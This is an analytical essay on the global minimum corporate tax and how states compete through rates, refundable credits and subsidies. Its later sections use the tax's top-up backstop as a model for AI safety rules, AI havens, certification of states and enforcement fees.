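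Michel also calls the costs of the tax strikingly large for the money it raises, but compliance costs alone don't support this. Bray and colleagues estimated that EU groups would spend €517 million a year on compliance. Even if the worldwide figure were ten times as high, it would be less than 7 percent of the lowest revenue estimate. The criticism therefore depends on the investment that companies may give up in later years, which can't yet be measured from the 2024 accounts.

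## How competition between states moved from tax rates to credits and subsidies

How much investment a country loses through the minimum tax depends partly on what its government can still offer companies. The agreement's 15 percent floor applies only to large groups' excess profit. Governments can still cut the tax on the rest of a group's profit, charge smaller companies less, or pay companies directly.

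### How far tax rates can still fall

The factory in the earlier example earns €200 million a year and can deduct €60 million for its payroll and assets. Suppose its host country taxes profit at 15 percent, and its government is considering abolishing that tax to attract more factories.

| | Ordinary tax of 15% | No ordinary tax, but a domestic top-up tax | No ordinary tax and no domestic top-up tax |
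|---|---|---|---|
| Host country collects | €30 million | €21 million | €0 |
| Other states collect | €0 | €21 million less the host's €21 million, so €0 | €21 million |
| Company pays | €30 million | €21 million | €21 million |

If the country has a domestic top-up tax, abolishing its ordinary corporate tax costs it €9 million and saves the company €9 million. Without a top-up tax, the country would give up €30 million to save the company the same €9 million. Devereux and Vella point out that negotiators therefore made tax cuts cheaper for low-tax countries by letting them collect the top-up first. They say competition can push a country's tax down to 15 percent of excess profit, with no ordinary corporate tax. A country gains nothing by going lower, because other states would collect the difference.

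Some countries may have to cut their ordinary corporate tax rate to stay competitive under the minimum tax. Suppose a factory would earn €120 million in a country with a 25 percent tax, or €100 million in a poorer country with a 10 percent tax. The owner keeps €90 million either way. If half of the €100 million is excess profit, the minimum tax raises the total tax in the poorer country from €10 million to €12.5 million. By cutting its ordinary rate to 5 percent, that country can bring the total back to €10 million, half of it ordinary tax and half top-up tax, and collect the same revenue as before.

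Countries with high taxes can sometimes offer a group a lower tax bill on a new investment than a haven can. Suppose a group already earns €100 million in a country that taxes it at 25 percent, and plans a new factory there that will earn €50 million. If the country left the factory's profit untaxed, the group's effective rate there would still be 16.7 percent, above the 15 percent minimum, so it would owe no top-up tax. A haven where the group had no other profit would have to collect 15 percent of the factory's excess profit or let other countries collect it. Vella (2025), in *The Global Minimum Tax and The Future of International Taxation*, describes this possibility but notes that constitutions may forbid special rates for individual companies.

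The deduction for payroll and assets leaves states considerable room to compete. Devereux and two colleagues estimated from the accounts of European companies that it would cover 37 percent of total profits in the first year and 23 percent after ten years. OECD economists, whom Vella cites, estimated about 30 and 20 percent. While the rules were still under negotiation, the EU Tax Observatory (2021) objected that a company with €1 billion of assets and €50 million of profit in a country without corporate tax would still pay nothing. The legal scholar David Kamin explained in Tax Notes (2022) that a broader minimum tax would have limited governments' fiscal flexibility more than they were ready to accept.

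### How tax havens protected other countries' tax rates

Kern argues that the minimum tax may intensify competition for factories. As long as companies can shift profit cheaply, a government attracts few factories by cutting its tax rate, and it can keep charging a high rate to companies that cannot move anything. Once shifting profit no longer pays, governments have more reason to bid for real investment.

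In a simple example, two identical countries can each set a tax rate of 15 or 5 percent, and a haven charges 5 percent. Each country has two companies that each earn €100 million a year. One is immobile and keeps its profit and factory at home. The other is mobile and can either shift its profit to the haven at a cost of €2 million a year or move its factory to the other country at a cost of €3 million a year.

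Before the minimum tax, the mobile company gains €8 million after costs by shifting its profit. If the other country cut its rate to 5 percent, the company would gain only €7 million by moving its factory there. Neither country can attract a factory with a tax cut, so both keep the 15 percent rate.

Now suppose a 15 percent minimum applies to excess profit, which is €40 million of each company's €100 million profit. Shifting profit to the haven no longer saves any tax, because the company has no payroll or assets there to deduct. But if one country cuts its rate on the other €60 million to 5 percent, its neighbour's mobile company can gain €3 million after costs by moving its factory. The first country loses €3 million of its €30 million in revenue but gains a factory. Its neighbour has one company left, which pays €15 million. If the neighbour makes the same cut, it gets its factory back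 and collects €18 million.

The cut also benefits the immobile companies, because governments can't reliably tell which companies would leave. When China charged foreign-owned companies a lower rate, Chinese investors sent their own money through shell companies abroad to qualify. The next table shows the total tax that one country's two companies pay to all governments, including the haven.

| | Mobile company | Immobile company | Total |
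|---|---|---|---|
| Before the minimum tax | €5 million | €15 million | €20 million |
| After it, if excess profit is €40 million per company | €9 million | €9 million | €18 million |
| After it, if excess profit is €60 million per company | €11 million | €11 million | €22 million |

In this simple case the result depends on two quantities:

change in revenue = (high rate − low rate) × (excess profit − immobile profit)

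The immobile company earns a profit of €100 million. In the second row, total excess profit is €80 million, so revenue falls by €2 million. In the third row, it is €120 million, so revenue rises by €2 million. The minimum tax raises revenue if total excess profit is greater than the immobile company's profit.

### How good the evidence is

The first part of Kern's argument has reasonable support. Studies by de Mooij and Liu and by Buettner, Overesch and Wamser found that investment became more sensitive to tax after countries restricted profit shifting. Juan Carlos Suárez Serrato found that American companies that lost the ability to shift profits to Puerto Rico moved investment abroad and cut jobs in the United States. The British estimates by Bilicka and colleagues also fit, since companies that shift profits react less than half as strongly to a tax increase as those that don't.

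The ratio is much less certain. Kern makes a rough estimate from American tax data, treating the income that companies report in the United States as immobile because they could have moved it and did not. The ratio comes out below one, but Kern stresses that nobody has estimated it rigorously. The American figure for excess profit comes from GILTI, the tax on foreign subsidiaries. It leaves out excess profit that companies earn at home, which makes the ratio look too low. Companies might also move some of the income classed as immobile if other countries cut their rates further.

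Kern thinks the minimum tax could be beneficial on balance even if an accurate ratio were somewhat below one, for two reasons. Companies save what they used to spend on shifting profit, which is €2 million a year for the mobile company in the example. Factories are also harder to move than profits, so competition for them should push tax rates down less. But Kern expects the harm to be significant if the ratio is far below one.

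*The global minimum tax raises more revenues than you think* (Janeba and Schjelderup, 2023) finds that when companies shift less profit, foreign investment becomes more valuable to governments, and they compete harder for it. In the paper's model, the extra subsidies exactly cancel the revenue gain if governments compete by paying companies fixed sums, but revenue may rise if they compete through tax rates. Vella cites a simulation in which the differences in tax rates that influence where companies invest are about as large under a 15 percent minimum as they were before.

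Wei Cui doubts that capital moves so easily. *The Mirage of Mobile Capital* argues that know-how and customer relationships often depend on particular employees and customers, and that intangibles seem mobile mainly because tax law lets companies assign the income from them almost anywhere. If so, more profit is immobile than Kern's critics might assume, but fewer companies would move in response to a tax cut, so governments would have less reason to offer one.

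Kern would prefer to apply a minimum rate to the deducted profit as well, which would limit competition for factories without allowing more profit shifting. Since many governments agreed to the tax only because of the deduction, Kern would otherwise let groups average their tax rates across countries. American groups can already do this under the side-by-side system. By Kern's reasoning, that system's exemption allows more profit shifting but also gives countries less reason to cut taxes for American factories.

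### Lower rates for smaller companies

Countries can also compete for groups below the €750 million revenue threshold. Andreas Haufler and Hayato Kato model this competition in *A Global Minimum Tax for Large Firms Only*. They calculate that about 30 percent of multinationals are above the threshold and earn roughly 90 percent of total multinational profits, leaving more than €300 billion of profit outside the minimum tax.

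In the model, each company decides what share of its profit to shift to a haven:

share shifted = (home tax rate − haven tax rate) ÷ difficulty of shifting

Suppose the home rate is 25 percent and the difficulty is 0.5. A haven that charges 12.5 percent attracts a quarter of each company's profit and collects €3.125 million for every €100 million the company earns. At 15 percent it attracts a fifth and collects €3 million, and at 20 percent it attracts a tenth and collects €2 million. So a haven that must charge large groups more has a reason to keep a lower rate for small ones.

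But a single rate for all companies can also benefit the haven. If the haven commits to charging every company the minimum, the high-tax country has less profit to lose and raises its own rate, which makes the haven more attractive again. Haufler and Kato find that this benefit is decisive when the minimum is low. Havens that decide together still choose a single rate when the minimum is 15 percent, but charge small companies less when it is 16 percent. Havens that decide separately already charge small companies less at 15 percent.

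Actual policies are close to this boundary. Bulgaria, Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates, Ireland, Hungary and Switzerland have kept lower rates for smaller companies. Gibraltar raised its rate from 12.5 to 15 percent for all companies in 2024, and Cyprus did the same in 2026. The estimated worldwide revenue gain is $149 billion to $156 billion a year in the latest version of the model, up from $136 billion in an earlier version. But Haufler and Kato leave out both the deduction for payroll and assets and the choice of where to build factories, so their results do not test Kern's argument.

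### What governments offer instead of low rates

A government can also keep its tax rate and give companies money. The top-up calculation treats grants and refundable credits as income, so a company loses at most 15 percent of their value to the top-up tax.

Ireland adjusted its research credit to this rule. When the minimum tax took effect there in 2024, the government raised the credit from 25 to 30 percent of a company's research spending. A group that spends €100 million on research and owes top-up tax keeps at least €25.5 million of the new €30 million credit, slightly more than the €25 million it received before. The budget of October 2025 raised the credit again, to 35 percent from 2026. The same group then keeps at least €29.75 million, which is €4.75 million more than it received before the minimum tax.

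Singapore announced a refundable investment credit in February 2024, less than a year before its domestic top-up tax began. The credit covers up to half of a company's eligible spending on projects such as new factories and research, and the government pays out any unused amount within four years. Barbados also introduced refundable credits for jobs and research in 2024. Vella notes that Barbados's tax authority can refuse the job credit if a company's payroll is unreasonably large for its business.

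Other governments are using top-up revenue to pay for support, as Guernsey plans to do. Michel's *OECD Rules Risk Fueling Competition for State Subsidies* mentions a Reuters report that Vietnam was considering compensating Samsung and other foreign companies. On 31 December 2024 Vietnam created an investment support fund that draws on its top-up revenue. The fund can pay part of a company's spending on training, research and equipment, and up to half the initial cost of certain research centres for semiconductors and AI. In May 2025 voters in the Swiss canton of Basel-Stadt, where Roche and Novartis have their headquarters, approved a support package of 150 million to 500 million francs a year, mostly for innovation.

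Governments would have offered some of this support anyway. Ireland had a research credit long before the minimum tax, and the United States began subsidising semiconductor factories under the CHIPS Act for strategic reasons. But the timing of the Irish and Singaporean measures and the funding of the Vietnamese one link them closely to the new tax.

Michel considers this a change for the worse, because a low tax rate is open to every company while subsidies favour the companies that officials choose. However, a company usually has to hire people or build something to get a subsidy, whereas it can often get a haven's low tax rate just by booking profit there.

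Vella shows that a generous credit can make profit shifting worthwhile again. Suppose a group earns €100 million in a country with a 15 percent tax and pays €15 million. A haven has no ordinary corporate tax, but it charges a domestic top-up tax and offers a refundable credit for the full cost of wages. The group spends €10 million on staff there, their work brings in €10 million, and the group shifts its €100 million of profit to the haven.

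| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Shifted profit plus the credit | €110 million |
| Excess profit after deducting 5% of payroll | €109.5 million |
| Top-up tax at 15% | €16.425 million |
| Top-up tax minus the €10 million credit | €6.425 million |

The group saves about €8.6 million, less what it spends on shifting the profit. The haven gains €6.425 million after paying the credit, and the first country loses €15 million. Other states could object that the credit is a hidden refund of the top-up tax, but they would have to show that the credit is related to that tax. Vella calls the test circular because whether a benefit breaks the rules depends on whether it conflicts with the rules' intended outcome, and governments never agreed on a principle for how much competition the rules should allow.

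### Vella's case against taxing profit where it originates

Vella traces these problems to the system the minimum tax was supposed to rescue. Countries tax multinationals mainly where they have subsidiaries, staff and assets. Companies can move all three, so each country has an incentive to undercut the others. The minimum tax restrains that competition but leaves the incentive in place. It also needed the consent of governments that wanted to keep competing, which helps explain the low rate and the deduction, and probably the lenient treatment of credits. Vella therefore thinks better drafting could not have fixed the main weaknesses.

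Vella instead favours taxing profit where a company's customers are, since companies can't easily move them. If France taxed the profit on sales to French customers, moving a trademark or a factory to a haven would not change a company's French tax bill. Republicans in the US House of Representatives proposed such a tax in 2016 but dropped it after intense debate. Vella argues that a large country could introduce the tax without an international agreement. Companies could then produce goods there for export without paying that country's tax on the exports, which would give other countries a reason to adopt the same tax to keep their factories.

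Countries that export much more than they import could lose revenue under such a system. Vella quotes a 2019 commentary by Johannes Becker and Joachim Englisch, who wrote that a general shift of taxation to customers' countries was not in Germany's interest and that Germany's minimum tax proposal helped to deflect from it. Vella adds that the minimum tax now makes the switch harder because other countries would have to amend their rules to accommodate it.

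The diagnosis is convincing for profit shifting and tax rates, but less so for subsidies. Governments also subsidize factories to create jobs and to secure supplies of goods such as semiconductors, and they would still have those reasons if they taxed profit where customers live.

### What subsidies cost

One reply to these criticisms is that the cost of subsidies limits how far governments will compete with them. A haven can collect a low tax on shifted profit without spending anything, but a government that promises a company a €10 million grant has to find the money in its budget and defend the decision to voters. Vella agrees that cost and domestic politics may restrain governments, but says nobody yet knows by how much. He expects governments that competed aggressively before to continue.

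The restraint is weakest where the top-up tax raises the most revenue. A haven that collects €25.675 million from the group with the small office could spend €10 million on support for companies and still be far better off than before the agreement. In Janeba and Schjelderup's model, governments that compete by offering fixed payments keep raising them until they have spent the entire gain from reduced profit shifting.

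A poorer country with low-margin factories has much less to spend, because a factory whose deduction covers its whole profit adds nothing to a support fund. The country can still offer that factory a zero tax rate. But the minimum tax limits such offers for more profitable investment, so there the country has to compete with the grants and credits of richer countries. Vella notes that low taxes used to help poorer countries make up for weaker infrastructure and less stable institutions.

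## What an AI haven is and how a top-up rule for AI could work

Governments that want AI developers to test their models for dangerous abilities could face the same problem tax authorities had, because a developer might move to a state that requires no tests. A backstop is a rule that lets a second state act when the first has not met the agreed minimum. It could reduce the gain from moving, as it does under the minimum tax. How well it would work depends partly on what the developer moves.

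### What an AI haven could offer

An AI haven could offer developers a place to train models, a place to run services for users abroad, or a legal seat.

Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips, but the trained model is a file that the developer can copy to another country. People may therefore use it far from the state whose rules applied to its training. Long before today's chatbots, Google similarly did the work in one country and served users in others. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe in *AI regulation* how the company scanned books for Google Books in the United States, where it could rely on the fair use defence in copyright law. Europeans could use the service, but Google escaped liability under European copyright law because the copying had not happened in Europe.

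A company can also run a service in one country for users in another. Online gambling companies have long taken bets from players in countries that ban gambling. Those countries can try to block the websites, but blocking is difficult and can have side effects.

A company's legal seat is the place where it registers, and moving it may take little more than a shareholder vote. Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice* gives the example of Delaware, which raises about a third of its revenue from taxes on the companies registered there. Until 2022 a company needed all its shareholders' consent to leave, but since then a simple majority has been enough. Tesla and SpaceX have moved their registration to Texas, and Dropbox has moved its registration to Nevada.

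A haven can attract legal seats, like booked profit, with little more than a company register. To attract training, it needs data centres, electricity and a supply of chips. Training is therefore more like a factory than like booked profit, although a developer can rent computing power instead of building its own data centre. Services need servers too, but a developer can switch to servers in another country much faster than it could move a factory.

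Inference Magazine expects AI to make companies more mobile, because AI agents can move between data centres more easily than employees can move between countries. It also lists what still ties a company to a place, including its managers, shareholders and need to do business in large markets. The need for large markets matters most for a backstop, because other governments can withhold access to them.

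### Comparisons with offshore finance and shipping

Nussbaum (2023), in *Offshore*, compared AI with the network of trusts and shell companies that people use to hide money. In his example, a firm wants to use an AI model to produce election misinformation for a political party in a neighbouring country, which is illegal in the firm's home country. A holding company in Bermuda runs a model licensed from an Irish firm. It buys training data from a country with weak privacy laws, rents a data centre in Brazil and sends its profits to Guernsey. Regulators in each country would see only part of the business. But the party buying the misinformation is still in the neighbouring country, whose courts could punish it even if they couldn't reach the seller.

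Nussbaum also points to flags of convenience. Many shipowners register their ships in Panama or Liberia to avoid stricter rules on safety and working conditions elsewhere. He argues that if owners can do this with huge ships that anyone can track, governments will find software even harder to control.

In the United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, Tshilidzi Marwala similarly compares AI developers to merchants who avoided a king's tax by landing a few miles along the coast. Marwala warns that developers who find safety audits too burdensome might move to places with fewer rules, but gives no example of a developer that has done so.

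### How companies and governments respond to each other

Lancieri and his co-authors describe regulation as a game with three steps. A government first regulates what happens on its own territory, where it has inspectors and courts. Companies then comply, withdraw from the market, or evade the rules by moving the activity to a laxer jurisdiction while still trying to sell to the original country. Finally, the government either tolerates the evasion or extends its law to conduct abroad. In simplified form, evasion pays if:

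cost of complying > cost of moving + expected cost of the government's response

For physical goods the right-hand side is often large, because customs officers can seize a car at the border. It is usually smaller for digital services, which is why governments have sometimes had to take the third step. American and European competition authorities used to punish only price-fixing agreements made at home, but now also prosecute agreements made abroad if they raise domestic prices. In 2018, after a court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails stored in Europe, the US Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires American companies to hand over data under a warrant wherever they store it.

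Other states can also compete for companies that want to leave. A company that moves can share its gains with the new host through jobs and exports, which gives the host a reason to keep its rules weak while other countries bear the harm. Lancieri and colleagues cite Ireland, whose low taxes and light regulation attracted technology companies and led Luxembourg and the Netherlands to match its incentives.

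They nevertheless call evasion relatively rare, partly because companies expect governments to respond. If few companies relocate, that is therefore weak evidence that they can't, because they may not expect to get away with it.

The game can end with different national rules coexisting, with an agreement on common rules, or with separate national markets. Companies may also adopt one large market's rules everywhere, as Apple did when it put USB-C ports on all its new iPhones after the EU required them. For AI, Lancieri and colleagues expect mostly separate national rules with occasional cooperation, because governments have too much at stake to accept another country's rules. This is a reason to doubt that the whole world will agree on a safety standard, but the minimum tax suggests that a standard could have wide effects even if only some large markets enforced it.

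### Evidence that companies move

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from digital tokens, which start-ups sold online to raise money. In July 2017 the Securities and Exchange Commission, an American financial regulator, published a report that treated one such token as a security. Its reasoning could apply to many others, so sellers in the United States now had to expect enforcement. *Regulatory Migration to Europe* (Sharma, Bhatt and Giri, 2026) counted token sales in eight world regions from 2014 to 2021 to see whether they moved to Europe, which had no comparable crackdown.

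| Average token sales per month | Before July 2017 | From July 2017 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 2.6 | 18.7 | 16.1 |
| Each of the other seven regions | 0.5 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

The difference between the two increases is about 14 sales a month. Sales had not been growing faster in Europe than in the other regions before the report, but they began to soon after it. When Sharma and colleagues left out Switzerland, the United Kingdom, Estonia, Malta, Cyprus and Gibraltar, the estimate fell to 5.7, so these hubs account for more than half of the effect.

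The figure of 14 overstates the shift. Europe already had 43 percent of the sales before the report and had 50 percent afterwards. If its share had stayed the same, it would have had only about 2.6 fewer sales a month. The increase remains statistically significant when Sharma and colleagues use methods suited to proportional growth. But their comparison also shows a small relative increase for North America, of about 1.3 sales a month, whereas a large exodus should have produced a fall. They don't claim to have shown that the American report caused the change.

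The study also assigned each project to the country of its registered company where possible, so some projects may have moved only on paper. It is therefore better evidence about where companies register than about where they train models. A token seller needed only a website and a registered company, whereas the developer of a large model also needs a data centre.

AI companies have withheld products in response to rules more visibly than they have moved to escape them. OpenAI temporarily cut off ChatGPT in Italy in 2023. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold note in a ProMarket summary of their article that Meta and Apple delayed or avoided launching their latest AI models in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. A company that withholds a product avoids the rules but loses customers. A haven would be attractive because the company could keep those customers while still avoiding the rules.

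Developers warn that they or others will leave. OpenAI's chief executive said in May 2023 that the company might leave the EU, and in 2025 OpenAI told the American government that AI development would move to places with minimal oversight. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that such warnings serve as arguments for deregulation and benefit the companies that make them. He cites research by Anu Bradford, who attributes Europe's lag in technology mainly to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets. If Bradford is right, weaker AI rules would do little to bring companies to Europe.

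Abiri's evidence that regulation can help companies is less persuasive. Start-ups that completed a supervised testing scheme run by the British financial regulator later received 6.6 times as much investment as others, but the scheme may have attracted or selected the stronger ones. IBM reported that common standards for documenting data cut the time it needed to clear outside data by 58 percent, but this is weak evidence about the cost of compulsory safety tests.

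Abiri also argues that China restricts its AI developers. China has required security assessments of generative AI since 2023, and Baidu had to hold back its chatbot for about six months. Most leading Chinese models later passed within weeks, once developers had standardised their paperwork. A company that wants to serve the Chinese public has to pass the assessment wherever it is based. Otherwise, a six-month delay could well justify moving abroad.

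In a British survey that Abiri cites, 43 percent of technology founders said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad, with access to capital among the reasons. The survey measured only intentions, and companies have good reason to exaggerate how easily they could leave, but some do move their legal seats. The argument that developers would move their training to avoid safety rules rests mostly on reasoning about costs.

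### The minimum tax translated into AI rules

Each main part of the minimum tax has a possible counterpart in AI regulation. Most of the AI rules in the table below come from published proposals or existing laws. The proposals draw on other fields, such as aviation, so matching them to the tax rules is an inference.

| Minimum tax | Counterpart for AI | Where the AI rule comes from |
|---|---|---|
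| 15 percent minimum | Minimum safety standard | Proposal by Trager and colleagues |
| Revenue threshold of €750 million | Threshold for the computing power used in training | Proposal by Trager and colleagues |
| Domestic top-up tax | The haven applies the standard first | National regulators are in the proposal, but the order of priority is inferred |
| Income inclusion rule | The parent company's state applies the standard to training abroad | Proposal for rules based on headquarters; its use as a backstop is inferred |
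| Undertaxed profits rule | Other states make access to their markets conditional on the standard | Proposal by Trager and colleagues; partly in the EU's AI Act |
| Qualified status | Certification of states | Proposal by Trager and colleagues |

Suppose a group of states agrees that developers must test their most capable models, protect them against theft and fix serious problems before release. Suppose also that meeting this standard would cost a German developer €50 million per model, including the cost of delay. The developer could instead train its next model in a haven without such rules, at an extra cost of €10 million. It expects to earn €300 million from the model in the participating states and €40 million elsewhere.

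If no other state responds, the developer saves €40 million by moving. The haven might instead adopt the standard and have its own regulator enforce it. The developer would then spend the same €50 million there, plus the €10 million for moving.

If the haven does nothing, Germany could require the parent company to meet the standard wherever its group trains models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that a state's rules for the most advanced systems cover companies headquartered there as well as training on its territory. The CLOUD Act already imposes a comparable duty on American companies, though it concerns data rather than safety.

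The developer could escape the German rule by moving its parent company to the haven too. The other states could then bar it from selling the model until it proves that the model meets the standard.

| Who applies the standard after the move | Cost of the standard | Cost of moving the training | Gain compared with staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | €0 | €10 million | €40 million |
| The haven | €50 million | €10 million | −€10 million |
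| Germany, through the parent company | €50 million | €10 million | −€10 million |
| The states where the developer sells | €50 million | €10 million | −€10 million |

As with the top-up tax, the developer bears the same cost whichever state acts, so it gains nothing from the haven's refusal to act. It could still give up the participating markets, but it would lose €300 million to save €50 million. The market rule therefore works as long as:

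profit in the participating markets > cost of meeting the standard

If only a few small countries took part and the developer earned €30 million in them, it would do better to leave those countries. The undertaxed profits rule has the same weakness when too few large markets apply it.

An AI haven has less reason to enforce a safety standard before other countries do than a tax haven has to collect the minimum tax before they do, because enforcing the standard brings in no tax revenue. Its reason would have to be that developers would leave if they couldn't sell the models they train there abroad.

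### The foreign reach of the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, already applies to companies that put AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever those companies are based. It also covers some systems abroad if people use their output in the EU. If the German developer moved its training and its legal seat to a haven, it would still have to comply with the Act to sell the model in France.

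*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a study of how companies might avoid the Act, reports that some scholars see these provisions as an attempt to stop developers from escaping it by moving themselves or their models. It also cites research warning that developers could manipulate thresholds based on computing power. A developer might, for example, design its training to stay just below the limit.

The Act resembles an undertaxed profits rule that one large market applies by itself. It regulates companies and products, so it does not bar every developer in a haven with weak rules from the EU market. EU authorities therefore have to judge foreign developers one by one, even when the evidence they need is in a state that may not cooperate.

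A shared law can also leave gaps in practice. The Act provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop and test AI under a national regulator's supervision. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) expects some developers to choose whichever country's sandbox seems least strict. If this can happen among EU members under one law, a worldwide system that checked only countries' written laws would miss a lot.

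The Act does not apply to systems sold exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that similar exceptions recur in the countries it examined. Most of these rules would therefore not cover a haven that trained models only for foreign armies.

### Certifying states instead of companies

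Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify states. To qualify, a state would need laws that meet the agreed minimum and the ability to enforce them. Other states would ban imports of products made with AI from uncertified states. They could also refuse to export advanced chips to those states.

The proposal builds on three existing systems. In each, an international body checks how well states regulate, and other states apply most of the pressure to improve.

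| Field | International body | What can happen to a state that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | International Civil Aviation Organization | The United States can ban its airlines, and China and the EU have related policies |
| Shipping | International Maritime Organization | Foreign ports can detain its ships or refuse them entry |
| Money laundering | Financial Action Task Force | The body can put it on a public "black" or "grey" list |

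Shipping also shows that such a system can affect companies from states that follow the rules. Their ships may face inspections and delays if they have called at ports in a state that breaks the rules, which gives the companies a reason to avoid those ports.

For AI, Trager and colleagues suggest that each state license large models, the companies that train them, and large data centres. Their example thresholds are 10²⁴ calculations for training a model and 1,000 advanced chips for a data centre, and they expect the first figure to change as algorithms improve. A data centre could not rent computing power to an unlicensed developer. If the haven in the example became certified, the German developer would need a licence to use a data centre there, and the haven would have to check the developer's plans before training began.

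National regulators would oversee the companies, so states with leading developers would not have to open those developers to foreign inspectors who might steal secrets. A small state without AI experts could ask the international organization to monitor companies for it, but would have to impose any penalties itself. A small haven could therefore qualify without building a large regulator.

The organization would also judge results. The Financial Action Task Force assesses states against 11 outcomes as well as reviewing their laws, and Trager and colleagues want something similar for AI. This would be stricter than the transitional process for the minimum tax, in which a government certifies its own law. It would also help with the sandbox problem, where the same law can be strict in one country and lenient in another.

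In the strongest version of the proposal, a state could keep its certificate only if it enforced the trade restrictions against uncertified states. For the minimum tax, this would be like requiring a haven to adopt the undertaxed profits rule before other states recognised its domestic top-up tax. Enforcing an agreement usually requires some state to volunteer for a costly dispute, but under this version states would enforce by default and would have to act together to avoid doing so. Trager and colleagues warn that if a few states with key markets left, others could follow, or the agreement could be reduced to a weaker form. The American exemption from the minimum tax shows that a state with a large market may well demand special treatment.

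Governments can use chip exports to apply pressure in a way that tax authorities cannot, since a company needs no scarce equipment to book profit in a haven. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* likewise suggests that access to the latest chips could depend on taking part in the regulatory system. Such controls could slow training in a haven even if the developer had no customers in the participating states, but they would do little about a haven that offered only a legal seat.

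The import ban would be harder to enforce. Border officials can identify an airline or a ship, but they can't tell by looking at a machine part whether a model from an uncertified state helped to design it. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. Marwala suggests that, as a condition of market access, developers keep "governance passports", which are externally auditable records of how they trained and tested a model. These records would make checks easier, but regulators would still need a way to verify them.

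Nussbaum looks at two of the same fields and is much less hopeful, because money laundering remains widespread despite decades of international effort and shipowners still register in Panama and Liberia. But the popularity of those registries does not by itself show that the safety checks fail. A registry can keep its customers even if foreign ports make its ships meet the minimum standard, just as Guernsey has kept much of its business while collecting the top-up tax. Trager and colleagues also cite a review that found that most international treaties had failed to produce their intended effects, and that those enforced through trade or finance were the most likely to succeed.

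The proposal covers only civilian AI and assumes that governments can first agree on minimum standards. It would start with a small group of states and add others later. The group would need to include markets that are too important for developers to give up.

### A higher minimum tax on AI profits

A separate proposal would use the minimum tax to tax AI companies more heavily, raising revenue without affecting how developers test their models. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* argues that governments could lose much of their income if AI replaces workers, because they tax work more heavily than profit. In the average OECD country, taxes and social contributions take 34.9 percent of what it costs to employ someone, while the average corporate tax rate is 20.2 percent. At those rates, if an employer replaced a worker who cost $100,000 with an AI system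 and all of that became profit, the tax would fall from about $34,900 to $20,200.

Windfall Trust suggests raising the minimum rate for the most profitable multinationals from 15 percent to perhaps 25 percent. It also wants to revive Pillar One, the stalled plan to let countries tax large companies that sell to their residents. Its version would raise the share of high profits those countries could tax from a quarter to as much as half. Countries where people use AI services but few developers have offices would then receive more of the tax revenue.

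A 25 percent minimum would remove almost all the gain from shifting profit out of countries with a similar tax rate. The group in the earlier example, with €200 million of profit and a small office in a haven, would pay about €49.4 million there, compared with €50 million at home. Its saving would fall from about €20 million to €0.6 million. But the deduction for tangible assets would still protect some of the profit of AI companies that own data centres. For a data centre worth €10 billion, a deduction of 5 percent of its value would exempt €500 million of profit a year.

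Windfall Trust estimates that the higher rate would raise at least an additional $400 billion a year. That is probably too high, because it starts from the OECD's 2024 forecast for the 15 percent minimum, which the OECD has since lowered. American groups, which include several leading AI developers, are also exempt from two of the three rules for collecting the tax.

Windfall Trust acknowledges that tax experts will doubt the plan and presents it as a long-term strategy that an economic crisis could make possible. In 2021 the United States could not win enough support for a global minimum corporate tax rate of even 21 percent.

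## Where the comparison between tax havens and AI havens fails

The German developer in the previous section's example gains nothing by moving to a haven if another state applies the safety standard in the haven's place. But that state would have to pay for inspectors, whereas a state that collects an unpaid top-up tax receives €25.675 million.

### Who pays for enforcement

A large state has some reason to pay for inspectors, since an unsafe model could harm its own residents. A small haven would suffer only a tiny share of any worldwide harm but would get all the local jobs that developers bring.

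Governments could charge AI developers fees to help fund regulation. Faivre and Cen (2026) suggest this in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, pointing out that American tobacco companies pay fees that help fund their own regulator. Current public budgets are small. For 2026 the US Congress gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology at least $55 million for AI research, including up to $10 million for the federal centre that works on AI standards.

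If a fee only covers costs, the haven breaks even by enforcing the standard. A closer copy of the minimum tax would let it make a profit. Suppose the participating states charge €20 million to test any model that arrives without an accepted certificate, and let the haven keep the same fee if it does the testing itself. If a test costs €5 million, the haven earns €15 million per model. If it declines to test, the developer pays the €20 million to another state.

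Payment of a testing fee is much weaker evidence that a haven has enforced the rules than payment of a tax. The minimum tax has achieved its purpose once a haven has collected €25.675 million and kept it. But a haven that has collected a €20 million testing fee may have tested the model badly, and it would attract the most business by passing every model quickly. Paying havens to enforce a standard therefore makes outside checks on their work more important.

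Fines are less suitable because they raise nothing when companies comply, and a haven that imposed them would drive away the developers it wants. They can still be large. *Red Teaming AI Policy* gives the maximum fine under the EU's AI Act as €35 million or 7 percent of global revenue, which would be €700 million for a company with revenue of €10 billion.

A levy on the use of AI would bring in steadier revenue. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a "token tax", a surcharge on the units of text that AI companies bill to their customers. At a rate of 10 percent, France would collect €10 million if French consumers spent €100 million on AI services, wherever the computers were. The tax is meant to protect public budgets if AI replaces workers, but a government could spend the money on inspectors. However, the revenue would go to countries with many users, whether or not the models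 were safe. Faivre and Cen also warn that companies may pay a tax and carry on as before.

### Partial coverage and late enforcement

A tax that reaches 90 percent of the profit is a success, but a safety standard that reaches the same share of developers might still fail, because one dangerous system from a developer it misses could be enough for a disaster.

Partial coverage can nevertheless reduce the risk a great deal. Suppose 20 developers each have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, independently of one another. The chance of at least one catastrophe is:

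1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18 percent

If a standard makes 18 of the developers perfectly safe, the remaining two leave a risk of 1 − 0.99², or about 2 percent. So covering nine tenths of the developers removes about nine tenths of the risk.

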